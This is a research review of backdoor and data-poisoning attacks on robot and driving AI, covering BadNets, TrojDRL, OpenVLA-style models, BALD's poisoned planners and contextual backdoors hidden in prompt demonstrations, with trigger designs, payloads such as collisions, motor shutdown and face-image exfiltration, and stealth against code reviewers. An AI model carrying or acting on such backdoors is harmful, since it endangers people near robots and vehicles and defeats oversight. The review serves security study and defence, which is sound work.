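# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on embodied AI: optimised, physical, contextual and pipeline attacks

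## What a backdoor is and how robot models are built

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model performs normally. An attacker usually plants the backdoor during training, and chooses both the trigger and the payload, which is what the system does when the trigger appears. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world or a simulation of it, such as robot arms, household robots and self-driving cars. Its payload is usually a movement or stopping at the wrong moment, whereas an image classifier's is a wrong label.

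A user might type "put the cup on the plate" to a robot arm. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot models, tested a real arm on almost exactly this job. When the trigger is absent, a well-made backdoored arm puts the cup on the plate about as often as an arm without a backdoor. When the trigger, perhaps an ordinary toy block, is on the table, the arm lets go of the cup halfway, stops, or carries the cup to the bin. A buyer who tests the arm for a week without that block in view will find nothing wrong.

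### Two ways to build the arm

Engineers build such an arm either as a modular pipeline or as a single network. A modular pipeline joins separate parts, typically a language model that plans, a vision model that finds objects and a motion controller that drives the joints. The single network is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

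*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version of the modular design. A language model writes a short program for each instruction, and the program calls routines that engineers have supplied. One routine uses an object detector to find the position of a named object, and another picks up one object and places it on another. For the cup, the program needs only a line or two to find both objects and pass them to the pick-and-place routine. Programs can also contain conditions and loops, so an instruction to move right until an apple comes into view becomes a loop that runs the detector on every pass.

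Liang and colleagues adapted the language model to this robot by writing a prompt, not by training the model. The prompt contained hints about the available routines and a handful of examples, each pairing an instruction with the code that carries it out. Such examples are called in-context demonstrations, and a language model learns the task from them without any change to its weights. Whoever writes the examples therefore shapes the programs the model produces.

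Before the robot runs a program, a filter rejects code that imports libraries, accesses Python's special variables or calls the two built-in functions that execute arbitrary strings. This protects the computer, but a program can look sensible, pass the filter and still make the arm drop the cup beside the plate. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists later robot systems that still run on model-written programs, some of which compile the program into a more constrained controller. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck, because code is discrete and symbolic, while a gripper has to cope with contact, calibration and chance.

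OpenVLA is the reference model among VLAs. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions described it in *OpenVLA* (2024). *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls it the first fully open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, and *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says that many later models use it as their backbone. Its openness also makes it convenient for security research. When Li and colleagues compiled *AttackVLA*, most published attacks on VLAs had been run only on OpenVLA and only in simulation.

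One step of OpenVLA goes as follows. The model receives a single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and the instruction. Two vision encoders turn the image into a grid of patch features, and a small network called the projector translates those features into the form that the language model takes as input. The language model, Llama 2, then processes image features and words together and emits seven tokens, which stand for seven numbers:

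[Δx, Δy, Δz, Δroll, Δpitch, Δyaw, gripper]

OpenVLA represents each movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. A language model can only pick tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, which keeps a few outliers from widening the bins. If the range ran from 2 cm left to 2 cm right, each bin would cover about 0.16 mm.

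On a high-end consumer graphics card, the model takes about six steps a second, so a 20-second attempt at the cup task takes about 120 steps and 840 tokens. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the input as a history of length one, meaning that the model receives only the current image and the instruction at each step, with no memory of earlier steps. A trigger word in the instruction is therefore present at every step, while a trigger object affects the model only on frames that show it, though the effect can last if the arm has already moved to a position from which its normal behaviour can't recover.

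Newer VLAs differ mostly in how they output actions. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a successor to OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens and predicts several steps at once. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the common pattern as a vision-language backbone, mostly of two to four billion parameters, with an action head that produces either discrete tokens or continuous movements. The output format can limit which attacks are possible. Li and colleagues could not run two of the attacks in *AttackVLA* on one of their three models because those attacks assume OpenVLA-style bins.

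### What the arm learns from

A VLA learns by imitating demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a task, usually with a person steering the robot, that includes the instruction, the camera images and the action at each step. Training adjusts the model's weights so that, given an image and the instruction, the model assigns a high probability to the recorded action. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a community collection that pools more than 70 robot datasets. No single laboratory recorded all the demonstrations, so an attacker could plausibly contribute poisoned ones.

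A general model of this kind rarely does well on a new table with a new arm, so users fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular robot or task. OpenVLA reports using between 10 and 150 demonstrations per task and shows that fine-tuning can take little compute. Using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, the team updated the equivalent of 1.4% of the parameters in 10 to 15 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The success rate was 68.2%, against 69.7% when they retrained everything.

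Fine-tuning takes few resources, so many people can adapt a robot model and publish it, and a user may prefer to download one of these models. An attacker also needs very few bad recordings because the datasets are small. In a dataset of 150 demonstrations, 4% is six.

Most experiments on VLA backdoors use LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Li and colleagues used the LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10 suites.

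### Poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial examples

Data poisoning and backdoors are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from in order to change what it learns. It is a method, whereas a backdoor is a result, and each can occur without the other. Someone who scrambles the actions in a batch of cup demonstrations may just make the arm clumsy everywhere, which is poisoning without a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes an attack that planted a backdoor in an image classifier without poisoning any training examples, by flipping 84 bits in memory out of the 88 million that stored the model's weights.

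Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters at run time to cause errors in an untampered model. For the cup task, this might be a printed pattern beside the plate that disrupts the arm's movements. The attacker has to compute the pattern against the model, typically over many queries and usually under a limit on how much the input may change. A backdoor trigger doesn't require this search because the attacker can pick any cue and train the model to respond to it.

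Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples can look the same to an observer, who might see an odd sticker on a table followed by an odd movement. Some backdoor attackers also optimise their triggers, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The reliable test is whether somebody tampered with the system beforehand. The distinction also matters for defence. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in deep learning, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

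### The objective behind a backdoor

Most backdoors that attackers plant through training come down to one formula. In the notation of *AttackVLA*, slightly simplified, the training minimises

−E_clean[log f_θ(a | x)] − E_triggered[log f_θ(a′ | x′)]

over the model's weights θ. Here x is an ordinary input, an image with an instruction, and a is the action that the demonstrator took. The primed versions are the same kind of input with the trigger added, and the action that the attacker wants. The expression f_θ(a | x) is the probability that the model assigns to action a on input x, and E stands for the average over examples. The negative logarithm is a penalty: about 0.1 when the model gives the desired action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives only 0.01. The clean term preserves the arm's ordinary skill and the triggered term installs the payload.

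The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate,

α = M / (N + M),

with N clean examples and M altered ones. A fine-tuning set of 100 demonstrations in which the attacker has altered 4 has N = 96, M = 4 and a poisoning rate of 4%, the rate that Li and colleagues set for every backdoor method in their main comparison.

The formula as written gives both terms equal weight, but an attacker who can only add recordings to somebody else's dataset can't set the weights. Ordinary training averages over all examples alike, so the clean term has a weight of 1 − α and the triggered term α, or 96% and 4%. That 4% can still be enough because the two terms hardly conflict. If no honest demonstration contains the toy block, the model can lower the penalty on triggered examples without raising it on clean ones. Li and colleagues' survey *Backdoor Learning* attributes the vulnerability to the excessive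 learning ability of neural networks, which have the capacity to store a link between a trigger and a target alongside the task itself.

Their general version of the objective adds a penalty term for poisoned examples that a person or a program could spot. This term reflects a trade-off, because a blatant trigger is easy to learn but also easy to find. In robot data, the demonstrated action can also expose the poisoning. If the instruction is "put the cup on the plate" and the arm throws the cup away, the demonstration looks wrong to anyone who watches the recording.

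### Scoring an attack

A backdoored robot's clean success rate is the share of tasks it completes when no trigger is present. A competent attacker keeps this rate close to that of a model without a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials that count as a success for the attacker.

For a classifier, ASR is the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. For a robot, it depends on what counts as a successful attack. An untargeted attack makes the task fail in any way, while a targeted attack makes the robot carry out an action the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* uses three definitions. For attacks meant to disrupt the task, ASR is one minus the task success rate. For attacks meant to immobilise the arm, it is the share of trials in which the arm stays still. For targeted attacks, it is the share of triggered trials in which the arm performs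 the attacker's whole action sequence.

These scores are not interchangeable. The disruption score is by far the easiest to achieve, because an arm that fails by itself also counts. In one *AttackVLA* experiment, a backdoored copy of SpatialVLA, another open model, completed only 19% of LIBERO-10 tasks with no trigger present, which the untargeted definition would count as an attack success rate (ASR) of 81%. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and it isn't confined to weak models. OpenVLA's developers reported that it typically succeeded less than 90% of the time in their own tests. An untargeted ASR therefore means little without the clean success rate, and ideally it would also be compared with how an unpoisoned model performs with the trigger object in view.

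### From a stop sign to a video game

Training a large network was expensive, so people sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a trained model, then checked the model's accuracy on held-out images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg worried that a malicious trainer would only have to pass that check.

They first backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits, then a traffic-sign detector that distinguishes stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, using a dataset of 8,612 American road images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. All three backdoored detectors misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing their trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on signs without triggers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. They also stuck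 a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. Although this was only one photograph, it showed that a trigger pasted digitally into training images can work as a physical object.

The backdoor also persisted after partial retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American detector on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting detector was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish detector built from a clean American one. The effect was much weaker than the original 90%. The larger drop of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that responded only to the trigger. This also lowered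 accuracy on clean images somewhat.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first backdoors in systems that act, rather than label one image at a time as a sign detector does. It attacked reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Because there is no labelled dataset to tamper with, the attacker poisons the agent's experience: the states it observes, the rewards it receives and, if the attacker runs the training, the actions in its recorded trajectories.

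Kiourti and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on six Atari games, using a small patch in one corner of the screen as the trigger. When the patch appeared during training, the attacker gave the agent the highest reward for a target action and the lowest reward for any other. Poisoning only 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) was enough to make the agent choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. The attack also worked for a weaker attacker who could change only the states and rewards, as when a user trains an agent in a rigged simulator.

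In the game Breakout, the player must keep a ball in the air with a paddle. The Breakout results include a control that many robot papers lack, a normal agent tested with the patch on screen. It lasted 723 states on average before losing a life, while the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 states and the normal agent 613, but the spread was so wide that these differences mean little. The ball touches the paddle roughly every 20 states, so with the patch on screen a backdoored agent tended to miss the next ball.

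Kiourti and colleagues found that the detection methods available at the time, designed for classifiers, did not transfer well to agents. One method reconstructs a trigger by searching for a pattern that pushes inputs towards a single output. It came close to recovering the patch used in the targeted attack but missed it in the untargeted attack, where the agent had learnt to act at random and so there was no single output to find.

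The *Backdoor Learning* survey lists reinforcement learning among the fields in which researchers had shown backdoor threats. Kiourti and colleagues tested agents on games with a few discrete moves. They did not test agents with continuous outputs such as joint movements, though they thought an attack would probably work. OpenVLA's design happens to close part of that gap because it sorts every movement number into one of 256 bins. Controlling an arm therefore becomes seven classification problems per step, and the existing method for backdooring classifiers applies with little change.

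### Why a sequence is harder to hijack than a label

A robot model is not necessarily as easy to attack as a sign detector, even though the training recipe changes little. The detector's mistake ends with a single label, while the arm with the cup makes more than a hundred decisions, each of which changes the image that the next one depends on.

Untargeted attacks benefit from this because one wrong gripper value at the wrong moment makes the robot drop the cup, and no later step can repair it. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that small errors grow through repeated loops of perception, decision and action, and that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. For example, opening the gripper above the table is harmless, but it is dangerous when the arm is carrying a cup of hot coffee over someone's hand.

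A targeted attack is harder when the task takes many steps. The arm has to find the attacker's object, grasp it, carry it and release it in the right place, all while the trigger stays effective. If each of 120 steps independently had a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole sequence would succeed about 30% of the time; at 99.9%, it would succeed about 89% of the time. The independence assumption is too pessimistic because a good policy recovers from some slips, and OpenVLA's developers saw theirs recover from insecure grasps. Still, a targeted attack needs a backdoored model that is good at the attacker's chosen task, which may help explain why the earlier attacks that Li and colleagues collected in *AttackVLA* mostly made robots fail or freeze.

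*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors that cause a triggered misperception, a malicious plan or a harmful action. In a modular pipeline, these would sit in different parts, and an engineer can at least read the plan before the arm moves. A VLA uses one set of weights for both perception and action and outputs the action as seven numbers, so there is no separate plan to read.

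### Who can plant one

An attacker may have four kinds of access. One with access to the training data can contribute recordings to a dataset that others will use, but does not control the training. One who controls the training process can do far more, because they can change the objective as well as the data. This attacker trains or fine-tunes the model for a customer, or publishes the finished weights. An attacker with access to the prompt supplies the worked examples that a language-model planner learns from. Finally, an attacker may supply a software component, such as the vision model in a modular pipeline, without changing the other parts.

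The older literature covers only half of this list. *Backdoor Learning*, by Li and colleagues, ranks attackers by whether they provide the dataset, the training platform or the whole model, and assumes that the user controls the pipeline in which the finished model runs. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier, but it fails for a modular robot, which assembles its behaviour at run time from prompts and parts that may come from elsewhere. Two of the newer attacks exploit this.

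Four families of attack on embodied AI have grown out of these openings, and Ma and colleagues sort the literature along much the same lines:

- Contextual attacks poison the example prompts of a language-model planner, so that it writes programs with a defect that takes effect only when a certain object or scene comes up.
- Pipeline attacks insert a malicious component between the planner and the controller, which passes on false information when the trigger is in view.
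- Optimised attacks use control of the training process to separate triggered from clean inputs in a VLA's internal features, so that its movements go wrong only when the trigger is there.
- Physical-object attacks add altered demonstrations to the training data, so that an everyday item on the table switches the arm from the user's task to one that the attacker chose.

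## Poisoned planners and poisoned example prompts, 2024

A language-model planner takes a written instruction or a description of a scene and decides what the robot or car should do. Two research teams planted backdoors in such planners in 2024. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, fine-tuned the model, using a framework they named BALD. Three months later, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, altered only the worked examples in the model's prompt, leaving its weights unchanged. This second attack also needs a piece of the attacker's code on the robot, so the results are less alarming than they first look, even though altering a prompt seems much easier than fine-tuning a model.

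### A planner that arrives with a backdoor

In BALD, the attacker fine-tunes a general language model on driving or household tasks, with poisoned examples mixed in, and publishes the result on a model-sharing site. Users have a good reason to download it because fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy. In the highway test cases, GPT-3.5 picked the correct lane 68.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 100% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data, while one backdoored version scored 99.2%.

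Because the attacker runs the training, they can raise the poisoning rate until clean performance starts to drop, but the attack needs only a low rate. With the simplest trigger, 7.5% was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) near 100% on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2.

Jiao and colleagues add a requirement to the usual pair of clean and triggered objectives: an untampered model should respond to the trigger as though it were not there. If M₀ is the untampered model, q the query and t the trigger, the attacker wants

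L(M₀(q, t), M₀(q))

to be small, where L measures how much two responses differ. A phrase that confuses every model would make a poor secret, because users would run into its effect in models that the attacker never touched. In the tests, adding the trigger phrase moved the accuracy of untampered models by at most 4.8 percentage points on highway cases and 10 on street scenes.

BALD has three versions, which differ in what triggers the backdoor. In word injection, the trigger is an unusual phrase in the planner's input text. Jiao and colleagues had a language model propose rare phrases, tested them in worked examples, which takes less compute than fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned the model on the chosen phrase paired with false reasoning. In highway driving, the model learns to treat the phrase as proof that a lane is safe, so the car ends up in the lane with less time before a collision.

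Word injection requires an attacker to insert the phrase into the query while the car is running, which means breaking into the system. An attacker with that much access could simply describe a blocked lane as clear. The backdoor makes the attack harder to notice, because the tampered description stays true apart from a couple of stray words.

In scenario manipulation, the trigger is a kind of scene, such as a grey rubbish bin in the road ahead, and the payload is to accelerate. The attacker needs no access to the system at run time, and can put a bin on the road and rely on the car's perception system to describe it. To build the training data, Jiao and colleagues generated such scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, used a vision-language model to describe them, and used a language model to rewrite the reasoning so that it ended in acceleration.

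A model trained on these scenes alone also sped up in 96% of near misses, where the bin had a different colour or the object was a mailbox. Jiao and colleagues therefore added near misses with correct decisions to the training data, and worded the reasoning differently for the two kinds of scene. These false alarms fell to 12%, while the ASR fell from 94% to 78%. When they added near misses without the separate wording, the ASR was only 18%.

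The separate wording makes the backdoor precise but also exposes it. In the published examples, the model's reasoning contains an invented rule about bins, then a note that the rule applies, and only then a plausible case for speeding up. Anyone who read this text would immediately be suspicious, but no one would see it if the car passed only the final decision to its controller.

### Poisoning what the planner looks up

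The third version, knowledge injection, targets planners that use retrieval-augmented generation. Before such a planner answers, a search program finds the closest match in a database of past situations and advice and copies it into the prompt. Unlike earlier attacks on retrieval, which planted false facts in the database, BALD plants an accurate description of a particular scene, with sound advice. The entry also contains a trigger word that the attacker has trained the model to react to.

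Suppose the entry describes a red car of a particular make with its hazard lights on. When the planner's car comes up behind one, the search program retrieves the entry, which puts the trigger word in the prompt, and the backdoored model makes the decision the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't alter the query, and the database would pass a fact-check. The attacker needs to be able to add entries and test queries on the search program, but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

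The fine-tuning ties the payload to the word and not to any scene, so an attacker can write a new entry to choose the scene after the model is in use. All three versions of BALD still require the victim to run a model that the attacker fine-tuned, so the "limited access" in the paper's abstract applies only at run time.

Retrieval is the least reliable step in the attack. The entry about the red car worked on the highway in 95.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For street scenes, Jiao and colleagues used a more ordinary object, a rubbish bin, and the end-to-end ASR fell to 35.5% (11 of 31 test scenes). The backdoor worked every time the search program retrieved the poisoned entry, but the program usually retrieved a different one. The database held only 25 clean entries and three poisoned ones, and a vaguely worded entry would presumably do worse among thousands. An attacker can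 improve the odds by describing a rarer scene, but then has to wait for that scene or stage it.

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that work through a model's reasoning, describes a later variant. The planted documents contain fabricated chains of reasoning in the target system's own style, which makes the model more likely to adopt their false claims. Unlike BALD's entries, these documents would fail a check for accuracy, though they seem to require less of the model.

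### How well BALD worked

Jiao and colleagues tested three payloads: choosing the wrong lane in a highway simulator, accelerating towards an obstacle in street scenes, and leaving a knife on a bed in VirtualHome, a household simulator. An attack succeeds if the planner makes the attacker's chosen decision or, in VirtualHome, if the knife ends up on the bed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The last row shows BadChain, an older attack that poisons only the worked examples in the prompt, which Jiao and colleagues ran for comparison on models fine-tuned on clean data.

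| Attack | Highway (GPT-3.5 / LLaMA2 / PaLM2) | Street scenes (GPT-3.5 / LLaMA2 / PaLM2) | Household (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word injection | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 |
| Scenario manipulation | 95.1 / 74.2 / 100 | 78 / 86 / 36 | 85 |
| Knowledge injection | 100 / 96.8 / 95.2 | 35.5 / 35.5 / 35.5 | 100 |
| BadChain | 12.9 / 48.4 / 5.6 | 22 / 26 / 10 | 20 |

The abstract reports success rates for scenario manipulation above 65% and up to 90%, but the driving results range from 36% to 100%. The 100% result is weaker than it looks because PaLM2's backdoor also fired on 42% of near misses. Scenario triggers reduced ordinary performance too. On the highway, backdoored GPT-3.5 had a clean accuracy of 78%, against 100% after fine-tuning without a backdoor. It still did better than GPT-3.5 with no fine-tuning, so a buyer who compared it only with that model would see an improvement.

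I'd be wary of no single figure more than the household 85%.

The trigger there was any task set in the kitchen, which covers six of the ten standard test tasks, and Jiao and colleagues had to write 19 kitchen-free tasks to measure clean performance. Users would notice within a day if a robot left a knife on the bed whenever it visited the kitchen. The figure shows that fine-tuning can install the payload, but gives little evidence about whether the backdoor would stay hidden.

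The test sets were small too, as the paper acknowledges. Clean accuracy on street scenes was measured on 50 cases, and GPT-4 wrote the reference answers. Three people checked ten of those answers and agreed with about 90% of them. Most of the driving scores come from written decisions about single situations, not completed drives.

Jiao and colleagues concluded from BadChain's poor results that corrupting the fine-tuning is far more effective for an attacker than corrupting the prompt. But a few months later, Liu and colleagues achieved high success rates by corrupting the prompt.

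### The contextual backdoor, step by step

Liu and colleagues attacked planners that write programs, as in *Code as Policies*, by changing their in-context demonstrations. The attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker takes ordinary demonstrations for the robot's task and edits some of them. The edited instruction gains a certain word, and the matching program gains a call to one extra function.
2. The attacker puts a mixture of edited and untouched demonstrations into the prompt of a language model that other people use.
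3. A user gives the robot an instruction. If it contains the word, the model follows the pattern of the edited demonstrations and writes a sensible program with the extra call in it.
4. The robot runs the program. The extra function does roughly what its name suggests, but it also checks the camera for a chosen object and runs the payload if the object is there.

The backdoor thus has two triggers: the word, which determines whether the model writes the defect, and the object, which determines whether the defect runs.

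| Word in the instruction | Object in view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Clean program, normal behaviour |
| No | Yes | Clean program, normal behaviour |
| Yes | No | Defective program, normal behaviour |
| Yes | Yes | Defective program, payload runs |

Liu and colleagues chose trigger words that people already use for the task, such as "slowly" for a car, together with near-synonyms. The user therefore supplies the trigger unknowingly, and the attacker doesn't need the break-in that BALD's word injection requires. The match doesn't have to be exact. On a small robot car, the trained words gave an ASR of 90% to 100%, two similar words absent from the demonstrations gave 75% and 85%, and misspellings averaged 83%.

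The attacker's function uses the robot's own object detector to check whether the trigger object, such as a kite, is in view. The backdoored sign detector in the previous section, by contrast, had to learn its trigger, a yellow square, from pixels. Because the robot's detector already recognises kites, any kite can serve as the trigger, and the ASR averaged 86.9% across five different pictures of kites. The trigger can still fail if the detector misses the kite.

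*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that many attempts to talk a planner into harmful behaviour fail because the resulting program contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. The contextual backdoor also avoids this problem, because it asks the model for a single call to a harmful function that the attacker has already written and tested.

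### One model judges, another revises

Careless editing of the demonstrations gives poor results. When Liu and colleagues drew eight demonstrations at random from their pool, the ASR on an image-reasoning task was 20.6%, about what BadChain managed on household tasks. They raised it by setting language models against each other, on the pattern of generative adversarial networks, where one network produces forgeries and another tries to spot them. The objective, slightly simplified, is

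min over P_G, max over P_D of E[log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(x, F(x)))].

F is the target model, which writes a program for the instruction x, preceded by the demonstration prompt P_G. D is a second language model that acts as judge under its own prompt P_D, and y is a reference program from the attacker's pool. The judge estimates how likely it is that a program came from the pool. Revising P_D should make the judge better at distinguishing F's programs from the references, while revising P_G should make F's programs harder to distinguish. Half of the pool is poisoned, so to match the references, a program must include the extra call when the word is present and omit it otherwise.

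Attackers cannot compute gradients through a model that is available only as an online service, so they use another language model to revise the demonstrations. It takes the judge's verdict as input, identifies wording that seems unnatural, and generates replacements with explanations. It changes only the natural-language parts of the demonstrations, not the programs.

On the same image-reasoning task, the complete method reached 90.5%, compared with 78.4% without the written reasons and 24.8% with reasons but no contest. Most of the gain comes from the judge's feedback. That feedback may also explain much of the gap between the two papers, though it isn't the only difference. Jiao and colleagues ran BadChain on models that had already been fine-tuned on clean data to do the task correctly. BadChain also has to use false reasoning to lead the model to a wrong decision, which is harder than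 getting it to copy a harmless-looking call.

### Five kinds of harm

The payload can be anything that a function on the robot can do. Liu and colleagues tried five kinds:

- **Malicious behaviour:** the robot carries out a harmful action, such as driving into an obstacle. Their main experiments use this kind.
- **Loss of availability:** the function starts a heavy, pointless computation. In an image-editing task, the average time per job rose from 3.1 to 12.3 seconds and the computation rose about 23-fold.
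- **Shutdown:** the function disables the motors, which worked in 82% of 60 trials on a small robot car.
- **Privacy extraction:** when the camera shows a face, the function sends the picture to the attacker. This worked in 90% of trials on the same car.
- **Biased content:** an image-editing program asked to highlight the important people in a photograph picks out only the white ones. This worked in eight of ten tests.

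The last two do not require hijacking the robot's movement, and the robot could finish its task correctly while the camera images leaked. A test that measures only task success would not detect them, even with both triggers present.

### Results with GPT-3.5-turbo

The main experiments cover three systems. ProgPrompt plans household tasks in VirtualHome, and its payload is to throw a phone into the bin. VoxPoser controls a simulated robot arm, and its payload directs the arm to the wrong object. Visual Programming involves no robot. It answers questions about images or edits images, and its payload gives a wrong answer or alters the wrong part of the picture. A false activation is a case where the model wrote a defective program for an instruction that contained no trigger word.

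| Task | ASR | False activations | Clean performance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | 82.5% | 7.5% | 18% → 16% |
| VoxPoser | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Comparing image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 62.4% → 61.9% |
| Questions about images | 86.6% | 7.1% | 50.5% → 48.8% |
| Image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 66.4% → 63.0% |
| Object tagging | 92.5% | 9.4% | 77.6% → 76.8% |

The attack's main advantage over simpler ones is selectivity. An existing method for poisoning demonstrations, which Liu and colleagues adapted to the same payload, reached 67.2% on image pairs but also produced defective programs for 56% of instructions without a trigger word. It had mostly taught the model to insert the call everywhere. The contextual backdoor did so for only 7% to 11% of such instructions, though a developer who read a few dozen programs would still find the call where it didn't belong.

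ProgPrompt is the only household planner in the set, and its clean success rate was only 0.18. A planner that fails more than four tasks in five leaves very little room to show that a backdoor preserves normal performance. The baseline is also unsteady, since Jiao and colleagues measured 0.37 for GPT-3.5 in the same simulator with a similar set-up. Such a weak planner can still reach an ASR of 82.5% because the model only has to add one call, and the attacker's function handles the phone and the bin. The ASR therefore mainly measures how reliably GPT-3.5 copies a pattern from its prompt, and provides very little evidence of how well an attacker can steer a robot through a long task.

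Liu and colleagues write of poisoning just a few demonstrations, but they poisoned four of the eight in the prompt. Poisoning a smaller share gave a lower ASR and fewer false activations. Four poisoned demonstrations would also be hard to hide from a developer who spent a few minutes reading the prompt. The attack is therefore realistic mainly where users never see the demonstrations, as with a ready-made planner that they reach through an online service.

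### On the road

Liu and colleagues also ran the attack on two real vehicles, which few papers on planner backdoors have done. The first was a JetBot, a small open-source robot car, on an indoor model road. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its programs from 12 demonstrations, six of them poisoned, and the trigger was a picture beside the lane of a dog in a helmet. Each task was run 20 times with the picture and 20 times without. The attack success rate was 100% for keeping the lane, 90% for avoiding the car in front and 95% for parking.

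However, the car also failed in 20%, 25% and 25% of runs without the picture, by leaving the lane, hitting the car in front or parking badly. The increase of 65 to 80 percentage points is therefore a fairer measure of the attack's effect, which is still large.

The second vehicle was a full-size test version of a commercial self-driving vehicle, on an enclosed road. It had to drive straight and stop short of a cardboard box. It hit the box in eight of ten runs with an A4-sized picture of the dog, and in none of ten without it. In the other two runs with the picture, the distance and angle kept the detector from recognising it. In three of the eight collisions the vehicle warned and braked, but only in the last half second.

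Here the control is clean and the difference is hard to attribute to chance, but with only ten runs, a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers built the link between the language model and the vehicle themselves, adapting the chassis's control functions so that GPT-3.5-turbo could call them. The test therefore shows that a poisoned planner can drive a real vehicle into an obstacle if given the controls, but not that a vehicle on sale was open to the attack.

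### What the attacker has to supply besides the prompt

The paper's abstract presents the attack as poisoning a few demonstrations, but the threat model also assumes that the attacker writes the function containing the payload, installs it on the robot (perhaps in a routine update), and gives users a harmless description of it. Without that function, the poisoned program would stop with an error.

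Someone who can install code on a robot hardly needs to corrupt its language model. They could hide the same check for the same object inside a routine that every program already calls, and the robot would misbehave without any poisoned prompt. The poisoned prompt does make the function harder to find by testing, because it restricts the payload to certain instructions and keeps the function idle the rest of the time. But most of the potential harm comes from the function, and in this respect the attack overlaps with pipeline attacks.

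To test stealth, Liu and colleagues asked five Python developers to review 20 poisoned programs. None of them flagged any, but they could not see inside the function the programs relied on. The programs looked correct because their only flaw was relying on that function, which should not have been trusted.

It is also unclear how the poisoned demonstrations reach the victim. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could infect an online model directly, or download a model, infect it and publish it under a misleading name. But the demonstrations are part of the prompt, so a downloaded model includes them only if the prompt comes with it. The attacker is therefore distributing a package of model, prompt and functions. Such a package is plausible, and people do install similar ones, but distributing it is different from tampering with a model that millions share.

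### Newer models

These 2024 results are all on models from 2023 or earlier: GPT-3.5, LLaMA2, PaLM2, Davinci-002 and the first Gemini. No one seems to have repeated either attack on a 2025 or 2026 model in published work, but some related experiments give an idea of what they might find.

Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage*, wrote a hidden rule into the planner's system prompt instead of using demonstrations. The system prompt holds standing instructions that a provider sets and the user doesn't see. The rule ordered a four-legged robot to stop after a rare sequence of its own movements. In simulation, the attack worked in all ten trials for every combination of robot, room and model except one, where it failed once when the robot left the room too early. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma-3-27B. Obidov and colleagues inserted the sequence into the robot's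 recorded history by hand, so the trials don't measure how often it would arise by itself.

The models in *Silent Sabotage* followed their instructions, so the result is unsurprising. It still bears on the contextual backdoor, because an attacker who controls the whole prompt may not need elaborately tuned examples. Poisoned demonstrations have an advantage only where somebody might read the prompt, since an explicit rule is easy to spot.

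In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) follow BALD's approach more closely. They fine-tuned four models of seven to nine billion parameters to command a robot car, and used an ordinary two-word name for the car as the trigger so that the user would supply it unprompted. The average ASR was 83% across simulation and the physical car, and clean accuracy was above 93%. Poisoned examples made up about three-eighths of the training data, far more than BALD's minimum of 7.5%.

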